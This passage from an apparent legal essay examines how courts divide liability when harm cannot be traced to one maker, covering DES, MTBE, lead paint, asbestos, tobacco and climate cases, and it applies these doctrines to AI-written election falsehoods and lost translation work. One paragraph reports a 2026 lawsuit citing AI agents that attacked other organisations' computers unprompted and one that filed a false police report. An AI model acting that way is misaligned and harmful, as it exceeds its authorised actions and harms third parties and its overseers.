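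*UPF Litigation Update* (Agneshwar and Wiesner, 2026) reports that the judge refused to allow it. She accepted that he might plausibly allege that such foods can increase the risk of disease. But he had not shown that each of the 179 products was necessary to his illness, because removing one company or product would not have changed the outcome. She also rejected market share liability because nothing suggested that all the products were equally harmful. Agneshwar and Wiesner, who defend companies in product cases, call this obstacle "likely insurmountable". The claimant has appealed.

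Market share liability would not have solved Martinez's main problem even if the foods had been identical. In the DES cases, one company's pills could account for a daughter's whole injury, and the only question was which company had made them. Martinez knew who had made his food, but he might have fallen ill even if any single product had been removed from his diet. The translators have the same problem.

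Courts hearing PFAS cases still require a link to each company. The largest group of cases, in a federal court in South Carolina, has more than 10,000 claims over firefighting foam against hundreds of defendants. Investigating every contaminated site would be impractical, so in April 2025 the judge approved 12 representative sites, in the hope that the results could be applied to the other cases. He told the parties to find out whose foam was used at each one. National Law Review's *Unmasking PFAS* (2025), an article by defence lawyers, says he expected to dismiss claims against any company whose product was not found at the sites.

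This compromise replaces national sales with a sample of what reached the places in question. A court could sample the town's false stories in the same way if someone could tell which model wrote each sampled story.

In March 2026 a federal judge in West Virginia dismissed several companies from a drinking water case because the claimants had not specifically alleged that those companies used PFAS, according to Mealey's *Judge Nixes CERCLA Claims, Dismisses Some Defendants In PFAS Drinking Water Case* (2026). Claimants who can identify the source do much better. In August a judge in North Carolina held Chemours and a DuPont company liable for trespass after they contaminated residents' land, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemours, DuPont Liable of Trespass in PFAS Case Headed to Trial* (2026).

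### How many states accept the rule

Together, the two surveys show that the highest courts of seven states have accepted market share liability for at least one product. California, Florida, New York, Washington and Wisconsin accepted it for DES, Hawaii for clotting factor, and New Hampshire for the petrol additive MTBE, in a suit brought by the state. Michigan would be an eighth if its altered version of the two hunters' rule counts as market share liability.

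The surveys found no decision in 11 states. In the other 31, a court or a statute has rejected the rule at least once. That figure overstates the opposition, because in some of those states the only evidence is a federal judge's prediction about a single product. (A federal judge who applies state law has to guess what the state's own highest court would do, and usually guesses that it would not adopt a new rule.)

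| Product | Court | Year | Outcome | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting factor | Supreme Court of Hawaii | 1991 | Accepted | The claim concerned screening and warnings, so varying donors did not matter |
| White lead pigment | Supreme Court of Wisconsin | 2005 | Accepted, then restricted by statute | Products did not have to be identical |
| Breast implants | New York trial court | 1995 | Refused | Designs and warnings differed |
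| Lead paint | Supreme Court of Pennsylvania | 1997 | Refused | Pigments carried different risks |
| Handguns | New York Court of Appeals | 2001 | Refused | No duty; guns and marketing differed |
| Ultra-processed food | Federal court in Pennsylvania | 2026 | Refused | Products were not equally harmful |
| Polio vaccine | New Jersey appeal court | 2010 | Refused | The alleged defect affected one batch |
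| Cigarettes | New York trial court | 1997 | Refused | Smokers could know the brand |
| Childhood vaccine | Supreme Court of New Jersey | 1989 | Refused | Liability could deter production; another remedy existed |
| DES | Supreme Court of Iowa | 1986 | Refused | A matter for the legislature |
| DES | Supreme Court of Illinois | 1990 | Refused | Burden on courts; unreliable market data |
| PFAS | Sixth Circuit | 2023 | Dismissed without deciding on the rule | No link to each defendant |

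### What makes a court likely to accept it

Similar risk across the companies' products best predicts whether a court extended market share liability. When the risks differed, courts were more likely to extend it if the companies had been careless in the same way, as the patient in Hawaii alleged. Wisconsin's lead pigment case is the main exception, and the state legislature soon passed a law to block similar claims.

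The claimant also needs a good reason for not knowing the source. DES daughters could not have kept their mothers' pill bottles, and a hospital patient doesn't choose the brand of his clotting factor. Courts are much less likely to excuse a claimant who saw the brand or lost the product. They also expect proof that this kind of product caused the injury and that one company's product could have caused it alone.

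The successful private claims all involved serious physical harm, and none of the victims were harmed through a third party's crime. A claim probably has a better chance if the claimant has no other remedy and the market is small enough for a court to measure.

Even a claim that meets all these conditions may fail. By Bexis's count, the highest courts of six states refused market share liability for DES itself, while five accepted it and Michigan adopted its own variant. The town's claim is much weaker, because its losses are financial, criminals wrote the stories, and the developers' safeguards differ. Patients would have a more promising claim if a chatbot had told them to take a dangerous dose of a drug, several companies were running identical copies of the same open-weight model, and the patients could not find out whose copy had answered them.

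## Claims by governments for harm to a whole population

A government can sometimes sue for damage to its whole territory, and then it does not have to match each victim with the company that harmed her. Suppose a state has 10,000 wells, and a chemical that many companies sell has leaked into some of them. The state tests 500 wells at random and finds the chemical in 50, so about 1,000 wells probably contain it. If cleaning a well costs $20,000, the state has lost about $20 million. It can prove this without knowing which of the untested wells are polluted. The owner of an untested well would lose if she sued, because there is only a 10% chance that the chemical has reached it.

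The state cannot tell from the $20 million figure whose chemical leaked, so it also needs a rule for dividing the loss among the companies. It still has to prove that the companies did something wrong and that the law treats the damage as an injury. New Hampshire met all these requirements in its suit over the petrol additive MTBE, in which its highest court accepted market share liability.

### MTBE in New Hampshire's wells

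MTBE (methyl tertiary butyl ether) makes petrol burn more cleanly. In 1990 Congress required petrol in smoggy areas to contain such an additive, but let refiners choose which one. Filling stations throughout New Hampshire sold petrol with MTBE between 1995 and 2006, and some of it leaked. MTBE dissolves easily in water, travels through the ground almost as fast as the water and resists breaking down, so it often reaches wells that the rest of the petrol does not.

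New Hampshire sued several refiners, suppliers and chemical makers in 2003. All of them settled except Exxon, which went to trial ten years later. As Chief Justice Dalianis recounted in *The State of New Hampshire v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2015), the jury put the state's total loss at $816.8 million. That included $142.1 million for past clean-ups, $218.2 million for 228 high-risk sites, $305.8 million for testing drinking water wells and $150.6 million for treating them. The jury found that Exxon had 28.94% of the state's petrol market, so Exxon owed $236.4 million.

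Most of the polluted wells in this calculation were estimated, not found by testing. By the time of the trial, tests had found MTBE in more than 1,000 wells, 358 of them above the legal limit of 13 parts per billion. The state's experts used the test results, the positions of known leaks and the number of wells near them to estimate that 5,590 wells were above the limit, about sixteen times as many as testing had identified.

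Exxon wanted the state to prove its case one well at a time. The trial judge refused, partly because long-term testing of every well would outlast everyone now alive, and its cost would consume much of the damages. He also relied on a statute that makes the state the trustee of all the water within its borders, so the state was proving an injury to one resource it looked after rather than thousands of injuries to separate well owners. But he agreed that statistics would have been useless if the state had tested no wells, or had tested some and found nothing.

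The judge used six factors from the Restatement to decide whether market share liability was suitable. Five favoured the state, because MTBE from different companies was interchangeable, the state could not identify the source, the link between MTBE and the damage was clear, nobody had suggested another cause, and there was enough market data. Only the remaining factor, a long delay before the harm appears, favoured Exxon.

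### Why Exxon's defences failed

Exxon argued that the state could have traced the petrol, since records from 1996 to 2005 identified the companies that had supplied it. The courts answered that the records could be used to trace petrol only until it leaked. Once MTBE was in the ground, its chemistry did not show who had made it. An AI developer could make Exxon's argument more convincingly if its records contained its model's output, because a false story keeps its wording after it leaves the model.

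Exxon also objected that 28.94% was its share of all petrol, including petrol without MTBE. But companies mixed their petrol so thoroughly that the jury could find that all of it probably contained some MTBE. AI developers' outputs are not mixed in this way, so a developer's share of all text would not reliably indicate its share of false stories.

Exxon then blamed the people whose tanks had leaked, listing several thousand filling stations, hauliers, importers and others who were not defendants. New Hampshire law lets a jury assign fault to people outside the case, but Exxon had to prove their fault by showing that they knew or should have known about the MTBE. Its expert had not interviewed anyone at the sites, and the jury assigned no fault to those Exxon had listed. This defence would work much better for AI developers, because the people who flooded the town with false stories did so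 on purpose, and a jury could give them most of the fault even though nobody can find them. Under New Hampshire's rule, a defendant with less than half the fault owes only its own share.

The fact that most of the industry had used MTBE did not help Exxon either. In 1984 an Exxon engineer, Barbara Mickelson, predicted that adding it would triple the number of polluted wells and make treatment five times as expensive. A rival refiner, Tosco, decided in 1997 that long-term use of MTBE was not worth the risk. The jury could therefore find Exxon careless, which the state had to prove in the ordinary way.

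Exxon's last defence was that governments had encouraged the use of additives. New Hampshire had volunteered for the federal clean-fuel programme, and Exxon said federal law protected its choice of additive. The court replied that Congress had never required MTBE. The state's former environment commissioner also testified that New Hampshire would not have joined the programme if his department had known what Mickelson had written.

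The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New Hampshire v. Hess* describes a brief in which it argued that the judgment changed core principles of tort law. Exxon Mobil asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, claiming that a "trial by formula" had violated its right to due process. The Court declined in 2016.

A government can win damages for harm to its people without having to spend the money on them. In the Exxon case, the trial judge ordered the state to keep $195 million of the damages in a trust for testing and cleaning wells, after Exxon pointed to reports that the legislature planned to spend the money on other things. The state supreme court cancelled the trust because a defendant who loses an ordinary tort case pays a lump sum.

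### When many companies' products are in the same tank

Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, handled MTBE suits from around the country. In April 2005 she let about 80 of them proceed, according to JURIST's *Ruling on MTBE lawsuits against oil companies* (2005). For these cases she developed what she called the commingled product theory, an alternative to market share liability.

Each DES pill came from a single company, but petrol from different refiners gets mixed. Refiners put their petrol into shared pipelines, and each takes out as much as it put in, but not the same petrol. A leak from one filling station may therefore contain petrol from many refiners. *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether ("MTBE") Products Liability Litigation* (Scheindlin, 2008) applied a theory of liability for mixed products to polluted wells in Suffolk County, on Long Island. If the claimants proved that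 many refiners' petrol was completely mixed at the time and place of the harm, and that the mixture caused the harm, the court would treat each refiner as a cause. A refiner could avoid liability by proving that its petrol could not have been in the mixture.

The theory mattered in practice because almost fifty refiners were defendants. Their expert said that no gallon of petrol in the county could have contained molecules from every one of them. Scheindlin agreed that this defeated an ordinary claim that every refiner had polluted every well, but it did not defeat a claim under her theory. Giant, a refiner that began operating in May 2002, could not be liable for earlier leaks, but it could be liable for a well that opened in 2004. Companies that had supplied very little were not exempt, since the damages could reflect their small contribution.

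Higher courts have given the commingled product theory little support. In *In re MTBE Products Liability Litigation* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of $104.69 million for New York City against Exxon but did not rule on the theory, because the jury had not needed it. New Hampshire's trial judge preferred market share liability, because the commingled product theory only helps establish whose petrol was at a particular site.

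New York City won its case against Exxon under the ordinary rules of causation. Its experts testified that Exxon's petrol had reached the tanks of every filling station in Queens, that Exxon had supplied about a quarter of the petrol sold there, and that leaks were routine. The jury could conclude that Exxon had been a substantial factor in polluting the city's wells, and it deducted the damage that other companies had done. Market share was one piece of evidence of how much Exxon had contributed, but the city still had to prove that Exxon had contributed at all.

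In the flooded town, each story usually comes from a single model, so a resident misled by one story is like a DES daughter. The town hall is more like the owner of a polluted well. It paid for corrections because of all the stories together, and several models probably contributed to them. Under Scheindlin's theory, the town hall would not need to trace any story to a model, but it would have to prove that each developer's model contributed some of the stories. In Suffolk County, pipeline records and testimony from people who ran the pipelines and terminals provided the equivalent proof, but the town has no similar evidence.

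### Public nuisance

The jury in the New York City case also found Exxon liable for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public holds in common. Traditional examples are blocking a road and fouling a river. Water pollution easily fits the definition because everyone shares the water, but American courts have disagreed about whether lead paint does, since it poisons children inside private homes. A government that proves a public nuisance can ask a court to order the defendant to remove the hazard or pay someone else to remove it.

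In *State v. Lead Industries Association* (2008), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island overturned a verdict against three companies that had made lead pigment or taken over firms that had. The state had estimated the clean-up cost at $2.4 billion. The judges held that the claim required harm to a public right, meaning a right to something people share, such as air, water or a highway. They considered the poisoning of children in their own homes a set of private injuries, however many children were affected. The claim also required the companies to have controlled the pigment when it harmed the children, but they had sold it decades earlier. The judges said that a state must prove causation too, but the claim had already failed on the other two grounds.

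A California appeal court reached the opposite result in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a suit by ten cities and counties. It held that the community has a collective interest in housing that does not poison children. The three companies could be liable for helping to create the hazard even if they had no control over the paint by the time of the suit. The governments had to prove that each company had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous, because merely selling it was not enough.

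On causation, the California court asked whether the companies' promotion of lead paint had been a substantial factor in creating the hazard as a whole, so the governments did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall. The court still required a link between the promotion and the houses. It found no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, so it excluded houses built later, which cut the clean-up fund from $1.15 billion to about $409 million. The court held the companies jointly and severally liable, so the governments did not have to calculate market shares. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

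Courts have since treated opioid painkillers much as Rhode Island treated paint. In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), Oklahoma's highest court overturned an award of $465 million. It reasoned that the company could not control its drugs after selling them and that addiction harmed individuals rather than a shared right. The judges were also troubled that the company's liability had no causal limit. Johnson & Johnson had sold about 3% of the state's prescription opioids, but the trial judge had ordered it to pay for a year of the state's whole response to the crisis.

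Two Ohio counties won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart in a nuisance suit over opioids. In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024), Ohio's supreme court ruled that a state product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of a product, even if a county asked only for abatement. The court therefore did not rule on control, public rights or causation. Before bringing a nuisance claim over AI, a government would have to check for a similar statute, and the developer might argue that its model is a product so that the statute bars the claim.

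An AI developer that runs its own model has more control than a pigment maker, because it can cut off customers during a campaign. But it cannot recall a story already posted, so a court that asks about control at the moment of harm, as Rhode Island's did, might still find none. A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up control much as a pigment maker does. California's test does not depend on control, but developers would rarely be liable under it, because they do not advertise their models as a way to deceive voters.

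The story that the polling places have moved interferes with something the public shares, much like blocking the road to them. The translators' lost income is a collection of private losses, and a nuisance claim would not help them individually either, at least in New York. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court refused to compensate businesses that lost income when damaged buildings closed the surrounding streets. Only someone with a special injury can bring a private claim for a public nuisance, and these businesses had suffered the same kind of loss as everyone else in the area.

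### British Columbia's tobacco law

British Columbia's Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act of 2000 changed the rules of proof so that the province can sue cigarette makers for the combined cost of treating smokers. The province does not have to identify any smoker or prove what made a particular person ill.

The province must prove that a company breached a duty to people in British Columbia, that smoking can cause disease, and that the company's cigarettes were on sale there during at least part of the breach. The court must then presume that people would not have smoked if the company had not breached its duty, and that smoking made some of them ill. The court uses population data to estimate the cost and divides it among the companies by market share. Companies that broke the law together can be jointly liable.

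If the province spent C$1 billion on diseases caused by smoking, a company with 30% of the market would owe C$300 million. If the company proves that a fifth of the smokers would have smoked anyway, the court can reduce this to C$240 million. In an ordinary claim, the province would have to prove how many people smoked because of the company's wrongdoing. The Act presumes that all of them did unless the company proves otherwise.

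The manufacturers argued that the Act was unconstitutional because it reached beyond the province's borders, interfered with judges' independence by telling them what to presume, and unfairly applied to past conduct and singled out one industry. In *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco Canada* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected every argument. It held that the Act did not reach too far, because the costs arose in British Columbia. The Act also left judges independent, because they still decided the facts and weighed the evidence, and a legislature may change who has to prove what. The constitution did not forbid retroactive civil laws of this kind or laws aimed at one industry. The Court also thought the province had a legitimate reason for the new rules, because manufacturers have systematic advantages when smokers sue one at a time.

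The other provinces passed similar laws, but none of their suits reached judgment. The three main manufacturers sought protection from their creditors in 2019, after losing an appeal in a class action by Quebec smokers. In March 2025, an Ontario court approved a settlement requiring them to pay C$32.5 billion. About C$24.7 billion goes to the provinces and territories over roughly two decades, and most of the rest to smokers and a research foundation. The companies pay from the cash they held and a percentage of future profits, not according to their past market shares. No Canadian court has therefore had to use the Act's formula to divide liability, or to resolve the kind of disputes over market data that occupied American courts for years.

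### Group claims without a government

A class action lets one or a few people sue on behalf of many, but American courts are much less willing to accept statistics from a class than from a state. The phrase that Exxon borrowed, "trial by formula", comes from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together for discrimination. Their claims had too little in common, because thousands of managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court did let a class of workers use a statistical sample, because each worker could have relied on the same sample if they had sued alone.

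AI can make group claims easier or harder. If an employer replaces 1,000 hiring managers with one model, all the rejected applicants can challenge the same model. But a chatbot gives each user a different conversation, and a court may have to read all of them to decide who was misled. Claimants can reduce this problem by challenging an earlier decision that affected everyone, such as the decision to release the model without a safeguard. The translators have no common decision to challenge, because each client chose a model separately and at a different time.

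Some wrongs can be detected only across a group. Suppose a bank's chatbot should recommend an expensive loan to 400 of every 10,000 customers, but recommends it to 500 because of careless design. The bank has misled 100 of those 500 customers, but if the chatbot's answers vary at random, running it again would not reveal which ones. A court could use Weinstein's solution and divide compensation for 100 losses among all 500. Courts have been reluctant to do this without a statute. A legislature could also set a fixed payment to everyone who used the chatbot, so that nobody would have to prove what it would have recommended if it had been designed carefully.

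A state avoids much of this difficulty by claiming for its own loss. It does not need a court's permission to represent a class, and no individual's claim has to succeed.

### Claims against several platforms and developers

The social media trials of 2026 involved several companies' products but did not test any rule for untraceable harm. In March a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used them since childhood. It held Meta, which owns Instagram, 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. The woman knew which apps she had used, so the jury could divide responsibility based on her history with each.

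The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The penalties were for Meta's own misleading and unfair practices, so the state did not have to separate the harm done by Instagram from the harm done by other apps.

Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the claims in the eight states' suits against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. A state must prove that a statement of this kind was false, but it can then ask for penalties without proving which chatbot caused a particular injury.

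In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a single lawsuit in a California state court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* accuses the companies of building systems they do not fully understand and cannot reliably control. It cites AI agents that attacked other organisations' computers without human direction, and one that sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

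The groups want an injunction, a court order to change what the companies do, rather than damages. No one then has to prove which model caused which loss or divide damages among the five companies. The court can look at each company's practices and the risk those practices create. The choice is partly forced, because California's Unfair Competition Law does not let private claimants recover damages. The groups must still show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time or other resources to respond to the practice it is challenging.

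An injunction would not reimburse a town that has already paid for its corrections. The court would also have to tell five companies with different models exactly what to do, and a judge may think regulators are better suited to that.

### Which route suits the town and the translators

The flooded town's best hope is for its state to sue over false voting information everywhere in the state. One advantage of a statewide suit is that a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of each model's share of the stories. Suppose someone can tell which model wrote each story in a random sample, and one model wrote 10% of them. With 30 stories, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. With 400 stories from across the state, the margin is about 3 points. New Hampshire gained the same advantage by treating thousands of wells as one resource.

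The state would still have to prove that a developer did something wrong. The easiest wrong to prove would be a developer's false claim that its model refused to write election lies, for which the state could seek penalties under consumer protection law. Recovering the cost of the corrections would be harder. Some American courts do not let governments charge wrongdoers for ordinary public services, such as sending the fire brigade, and they could treat a public information campaign the same way. A statute like British Columbia's could remove that obstacle by creating a right to recover that cost. It could also make developers prove which of the stories people would have written without AI.

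None of these routes would help the translators much. A state could claim that it lost income tax and paid more in benefits, but it would have to subtract the extra tax from clients whose profits rose because translation became cheaper. New Hampshire had no such gain to subtract from the damage to its wells. A statute could make developers prove how many jobs would have disappeared anyway, a figure economists cannot agree on. But British Columbia's Act requires a breach of duty, and selling a good, cheap translation model does not breach any duty. A legislature could drop that requirement, as some recent climate cost-recovery laws do, but developers would then pay for the effects of lawful competition.

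## Proportional liability in English and European law

English judges divided liability by share without the statute that British Columbia needed. They did so in claims by people with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes in nearly every case. Lord Phillips set out the history in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). The disease typically begins at least 30 years after the exposure, and by then a worker may have had several employers who carelessly let him breathe the dust. Breathing more of it raises the risk, but doctors cannot tell which employer's dust started the tumour, so under the ordinary test of causation the worker could lose against every employer.

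In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, let such claims succeed. A worker had to show only that the employer had breached its duty and materially increased (by more than a trivial amount) his risk of the disease he later developed. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a cancer it had not caused, but thought it worse to leave the victim with nothing. He pointed out that without this rule, a company could escape every mesothelioma claim by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere.

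The Lords relied on *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), in which a man got dermatitis from brick dust. His employer was at fault only for failing to provide showers, so he cycled home still covered in dust. He won his case, although nobody could prove that showering before the ride home would have prevented the dermatitis.

### Paying for a share of the risk

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed, and the House of Lords answered that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks in 1958 at a company that later became insolvent, for about six months in 1962 at a company that became Corus, and for short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The lower courts held Corus liable for all the damages, less 20% for his carelessness while self-employed. The Lords decided by four to one that Corus owed damages only in proportion to the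 risk it had created.

Suppose a man worked with asbestos for 10 years at one company, 20 at the next and 10 at the last, and his loss is £200,000. If the dust was equally heavy and equally dangerous throughout, the companies owe 25%, 50% and 25%, or £50,000, £100,000 and £50,000. If the dust at the first company was twice as heavy, those 10 years count as 20, and the shares become 40%, 40% and 20%.

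The Lords heard two other appeals alongside Barker's. In one, insolvent companies accounted for 83% of the time a Mr Patterson had worked with asbestos, so his family could collect about 17% of the damages.

Lord Hoffmann reached this result by treating the risk itself as the damage. Risk, unlike a cancer, can be divided among employers according to how much each contributed. The victim can still sue only if the disease develops. He argued that joint liability is fair when a defendant did cause the harm, since someone else's part in it is no excuse, but less fair when the defendant only may have caused it. He cited the American DES cases, in which courts had chosen several liability for similar reasons.

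Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, everyone liable for a victim's mesothelioma is liable for the whole of the damage. In the example, the man's family can collect all £200,000 from a company that employed him for 10 of the 40 years. That company can then claim contributions from the other employers. If they have disappeared or cannot pay, a public compensation scheme reimburses it. *Barker* still governs other diseases that fall within the exception.

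### A small added risk

Enid Costello worked at a factory in Ellesmere Port from 1966 to 1984, mostly away from its dustiest areas, and died of mesothelioma at 74. In *Sienkiewicz*, the case over her death, the trial judge found that the asbestos in ordinary outdoor air had given her a risk of 24 in a million. The factory's dust raised it to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%. The judge dismissed the claim because the factory had not doubled her risk.

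The "doubling of risk" test requires an attributable fraction above one half. For the factory's dust, the fraction was 4.39 in 28.39, or about 15%.

Her family nevertheless recovered full damages. The UK Supreme Court held that *Fairchild* applied even though only one employer was at fault and the rest of the asbestos came from the air. It also held that an 18% increase in risk was too large to ignore. The 2006 Act then made the employer liable for all the damages, whereas under *Barker* the family would have received about 15% of them.

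Lord Phillips wondered why, if exposure measures risk well enough to divide the damages, a court could not also use it to decide who is liable at all. An employer responsible for 60% of the dust would then pay all the damages, and one responsible for 40% would pay nothing. He answered that the data on mesothelioma were too weak for this. Most of the data concerned heavily exposed workers, and scientists no longer believed that a single fibre starts the disease, so the risk might not be exactly proportional to the amount of dust. Courts would probably still have to divide damages by exposure, but only because they had no better measure.

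For other diseases he saw no objection in principle to the doubling test if the studies were sound, although he called a risk only just over double a "tenuous basis" for a finding. Some of his colleagues were warier of statistics. He also discussed an American example in which an unseen taxi knocks someone down in a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. The chance that the taxi was blue is not necessarily 75%, because the yellow firm may hire worse drivers. The same objection applies to using market shares to infer which AI developer caused a harm, because developers' safeguards differ.

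English courts have since combined the two methods. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man who had smoked and had worked with asbestos died of lung cancer. Population studies showed that asbestos had multiplied his risk several times over, so it had probably caused the cancer. The studies could not show which employer's asbestos was responsible, so the Court of Appeal applied *Barker* to that question. The six employers in the case accounted for 35.2% of his asbestos exposure and paid £61,600 of a £175,000 loss.

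### Why the exception stops at one harmful agent

The House of Lords had refused to go this far in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a case about a premature baby who went blind. Hospital staff had carelessly given him too much oxygen, which can cause blindness. But he also had four other conditions that can cause it, and nobody could tell which of the five had caused his.

Most of the judges in *Fairchild* said that asbestos was different because, as in the brick dust cases, a single harmful agent was at work. Lord Hoffmann at first saw no principle in this distinction, but in *Barker* he said he had been wrong. The exception now applies only if the other possible causes worked in the same way as the defendant's. Someone whose lung cancer may have come from either asbestos or smoking therefore cannot rely on it.

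One reason for the limit is that a mesothelioma victim knows he was hurt by asbestos, the danger his employers created, whereas nothing showed that excess oxygen had hurt the baby. Another is that careless doctors often raise a patient's risk when nobody can prove that they caused the outcome, so a wider exception could have become the rule in medical negligence. Lord Phillips suggested a further reason, that doses of asbestos may act together, in which case each employer may have contributed to the disease. Causes that work in different ways are less likely to combine.

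The agents do not have to be identical. Lord Rodger gave the example of two different dusts that cause the same injury in the same way. By that standard, false stories from different AI models, and those written by people, would probably count as one agent, because they mislead the readers who believe them in the same way. Under *Barker*, some of the exposure can come from innocent sources or from the victim, so the town would not have to rule out human-written stories before suing. Those stories would only reduce each developer's share. A careless developer whose model wrote 60 of the 500 false stories in circulation would owe 12% of the loss.

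The translators would fall outside the exception because AI, a weak economy and budget cuts take away work in different ways. Their position is closer to the blind baby's. Lord Rodger reserved the exception for claimants who have proved all they possibly can, and a developer could argue that the town has not, since better records or tracing tools would reveal who wrote each story. English courts have also used the exception almost entirely for disease, and the town hall has lost only money.

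### When nobody knows which maker it was

Legal systems outside England commonly make each possible wrongdoer liable for the whole loss. Oliphant (2016), in *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty*, traces much of this approach to section 830 of the German Civil Code. Under that section, if several people were involved and nobody can tell which of them caused the loss, each is responsible for all of it. Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia, China and Japan have similar provisions. German courts generally require that each defendant acted wrongfully and could have caused the whole loss, and that one of them did cause it.

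The Dutch Supreme Court applied its version of the rule to DES in 1992, in a case six daughters brought against several drug companies. A daughter had to prove that DES had injured her, that the company she sued had wrongfully put DES on the market at the relevant time, and that at least one other company had done the same. The company then owed her full damages unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills. She did not have to find or sue the other makers. The court rejected market share liability because victims would then have borne the loss whenever a maker was bankrupt or untraceable. A lower court could still refuse full liability where it would be unacceptable, for instance because the company was very unlikely to have caused the injury.

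France had only two main suppliers of DES, so its cases were more like that of the two hunters. In 2009 its highest civil court held that once a woman had proved that DES caused her illness, each company had to prove that its own product had not caused it. The court applied the same rule in 2010 to the case of a patient who could have caught an infection in more than one hospital.

The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a model code that scholars published in 2005, take the proportional approach. Under Article 3:103, when several activities could each have caused the damage alone, each counts as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it was responsible. The article applies the same method when it is uncertain which victims an activity harmed. If 150 translators lost their main client, AI caused 50 of those losses, and the developer had done something wrong, each translator would recover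 a third of her loss. No country has to follow the *Principles*, however, and the translators would still have to identify something the developer did wrong.

The difference is large for a small company. The table shows the most a victim could collect from a defendant that contributed 10% of the risk behind a loss of 100,000 euros or pounds.

| Rule | Where it applies | Most the defendant can owe |
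|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 830 | Wrongdoers, one of whom must have caused the loss | 100,000 |
| Dutch DES ruling, 1992 | DES makers, even if others are missing | 100,000 |
| French DES rulings, 2009 | DES makers that cannot clear themselves | 100,000 |
| *Principles of European Tort Law*, article 3:103 | A model code with no legal force | 10,000 |
| *Barker* | English cases within the exception, except mesothelioma | 10,000 |
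| Compensation Act 2006 | Mesothelioma in the UK | 100,000 |

Oliphant finds it incoherent that the hunters must pay in full while the drug companies in the American DES cases pay only a share, because he thinks the reasons for holding the companies liable are stronger. In an ideal DES case, every claimant was wronged and every company certainly injured someone. In the hunters' case, the victim was certainly wronged, but either hunter may have injured nobody.

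Oliphant's ranking is useful for deciding whether to impose liability, but less useful for deciding how much to impose. A company that certainly injured 300 of 1,000 daughters should pay for 300 injuries, but that is a weak reason to make it pay for the other 700. He says that no single outcome is necessarily correct, and asks only that courts be stricter where the case for liability is stronger.

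Dutch judges have also divided a loss between different causal agents, which the English exception does not allow. In *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006), a smoker who had worked with asbestos developed lung cancer. An expert put the chance that asbestos had caused it at 55%, and the employer paid 55% of the damages. A similar rule might let a court divide the translators' losses between AI and a weak economy. But in 2010 the Dutch Supreme Court urged restraint and refused to extend the rule to an investor whose bank had failed to warn him about his portfolio.

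### A share of the world's emissions

Greenhouse gases from every source mix in the air, so nobody has to ask whose gas caused a particular flood. Each tonne adds a little to the warming. The difficulty is that any one company's contribution looks tiny.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake in Peru. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that melting ice had made a flood more likely. He wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting the house, in proportion to its share of the world's industrial emissions. By the end of the case his lawyers put that share at 0.38%, and the claim was worth about €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

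A court in Essen dismissed the claim against RWE in 2016 because nobody could trace mixed emissions to one company, according to the law firm Ashurst. In its May 2025 judgment on appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed. It reasoned that the danger would have been slightly smaller without RWE's emissions, which satisfied the but-for test. The presiding judge said that a polluter might have to pay for prevention in proportion to its share of emissions, according to the press release in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025).

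RWE objected that 0.38% of the world's emissions was too little to matter. The judges instead compared its share with those of other emitters, and by that measure RWE was one of the largest. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) explains that this comparison also spares ordinary people and farms, since only emissions far above the average can lead to liability. The judges added that RWE could have foreseen the danger from the mid-1960s onward, and that its government permits did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a threat to his property.

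He lost because he could not prove that the threat was serious enough. The court's experts estimated that a flood had about a 1% chance of reaching his house within 30 years. His own expert proposed multiplying that figure by two to four to allow for further warming, but the judges said it would still be under 5%. Verfassungsblog criticises the court's experts for leaving out rockfalls, which can also set off such floods.

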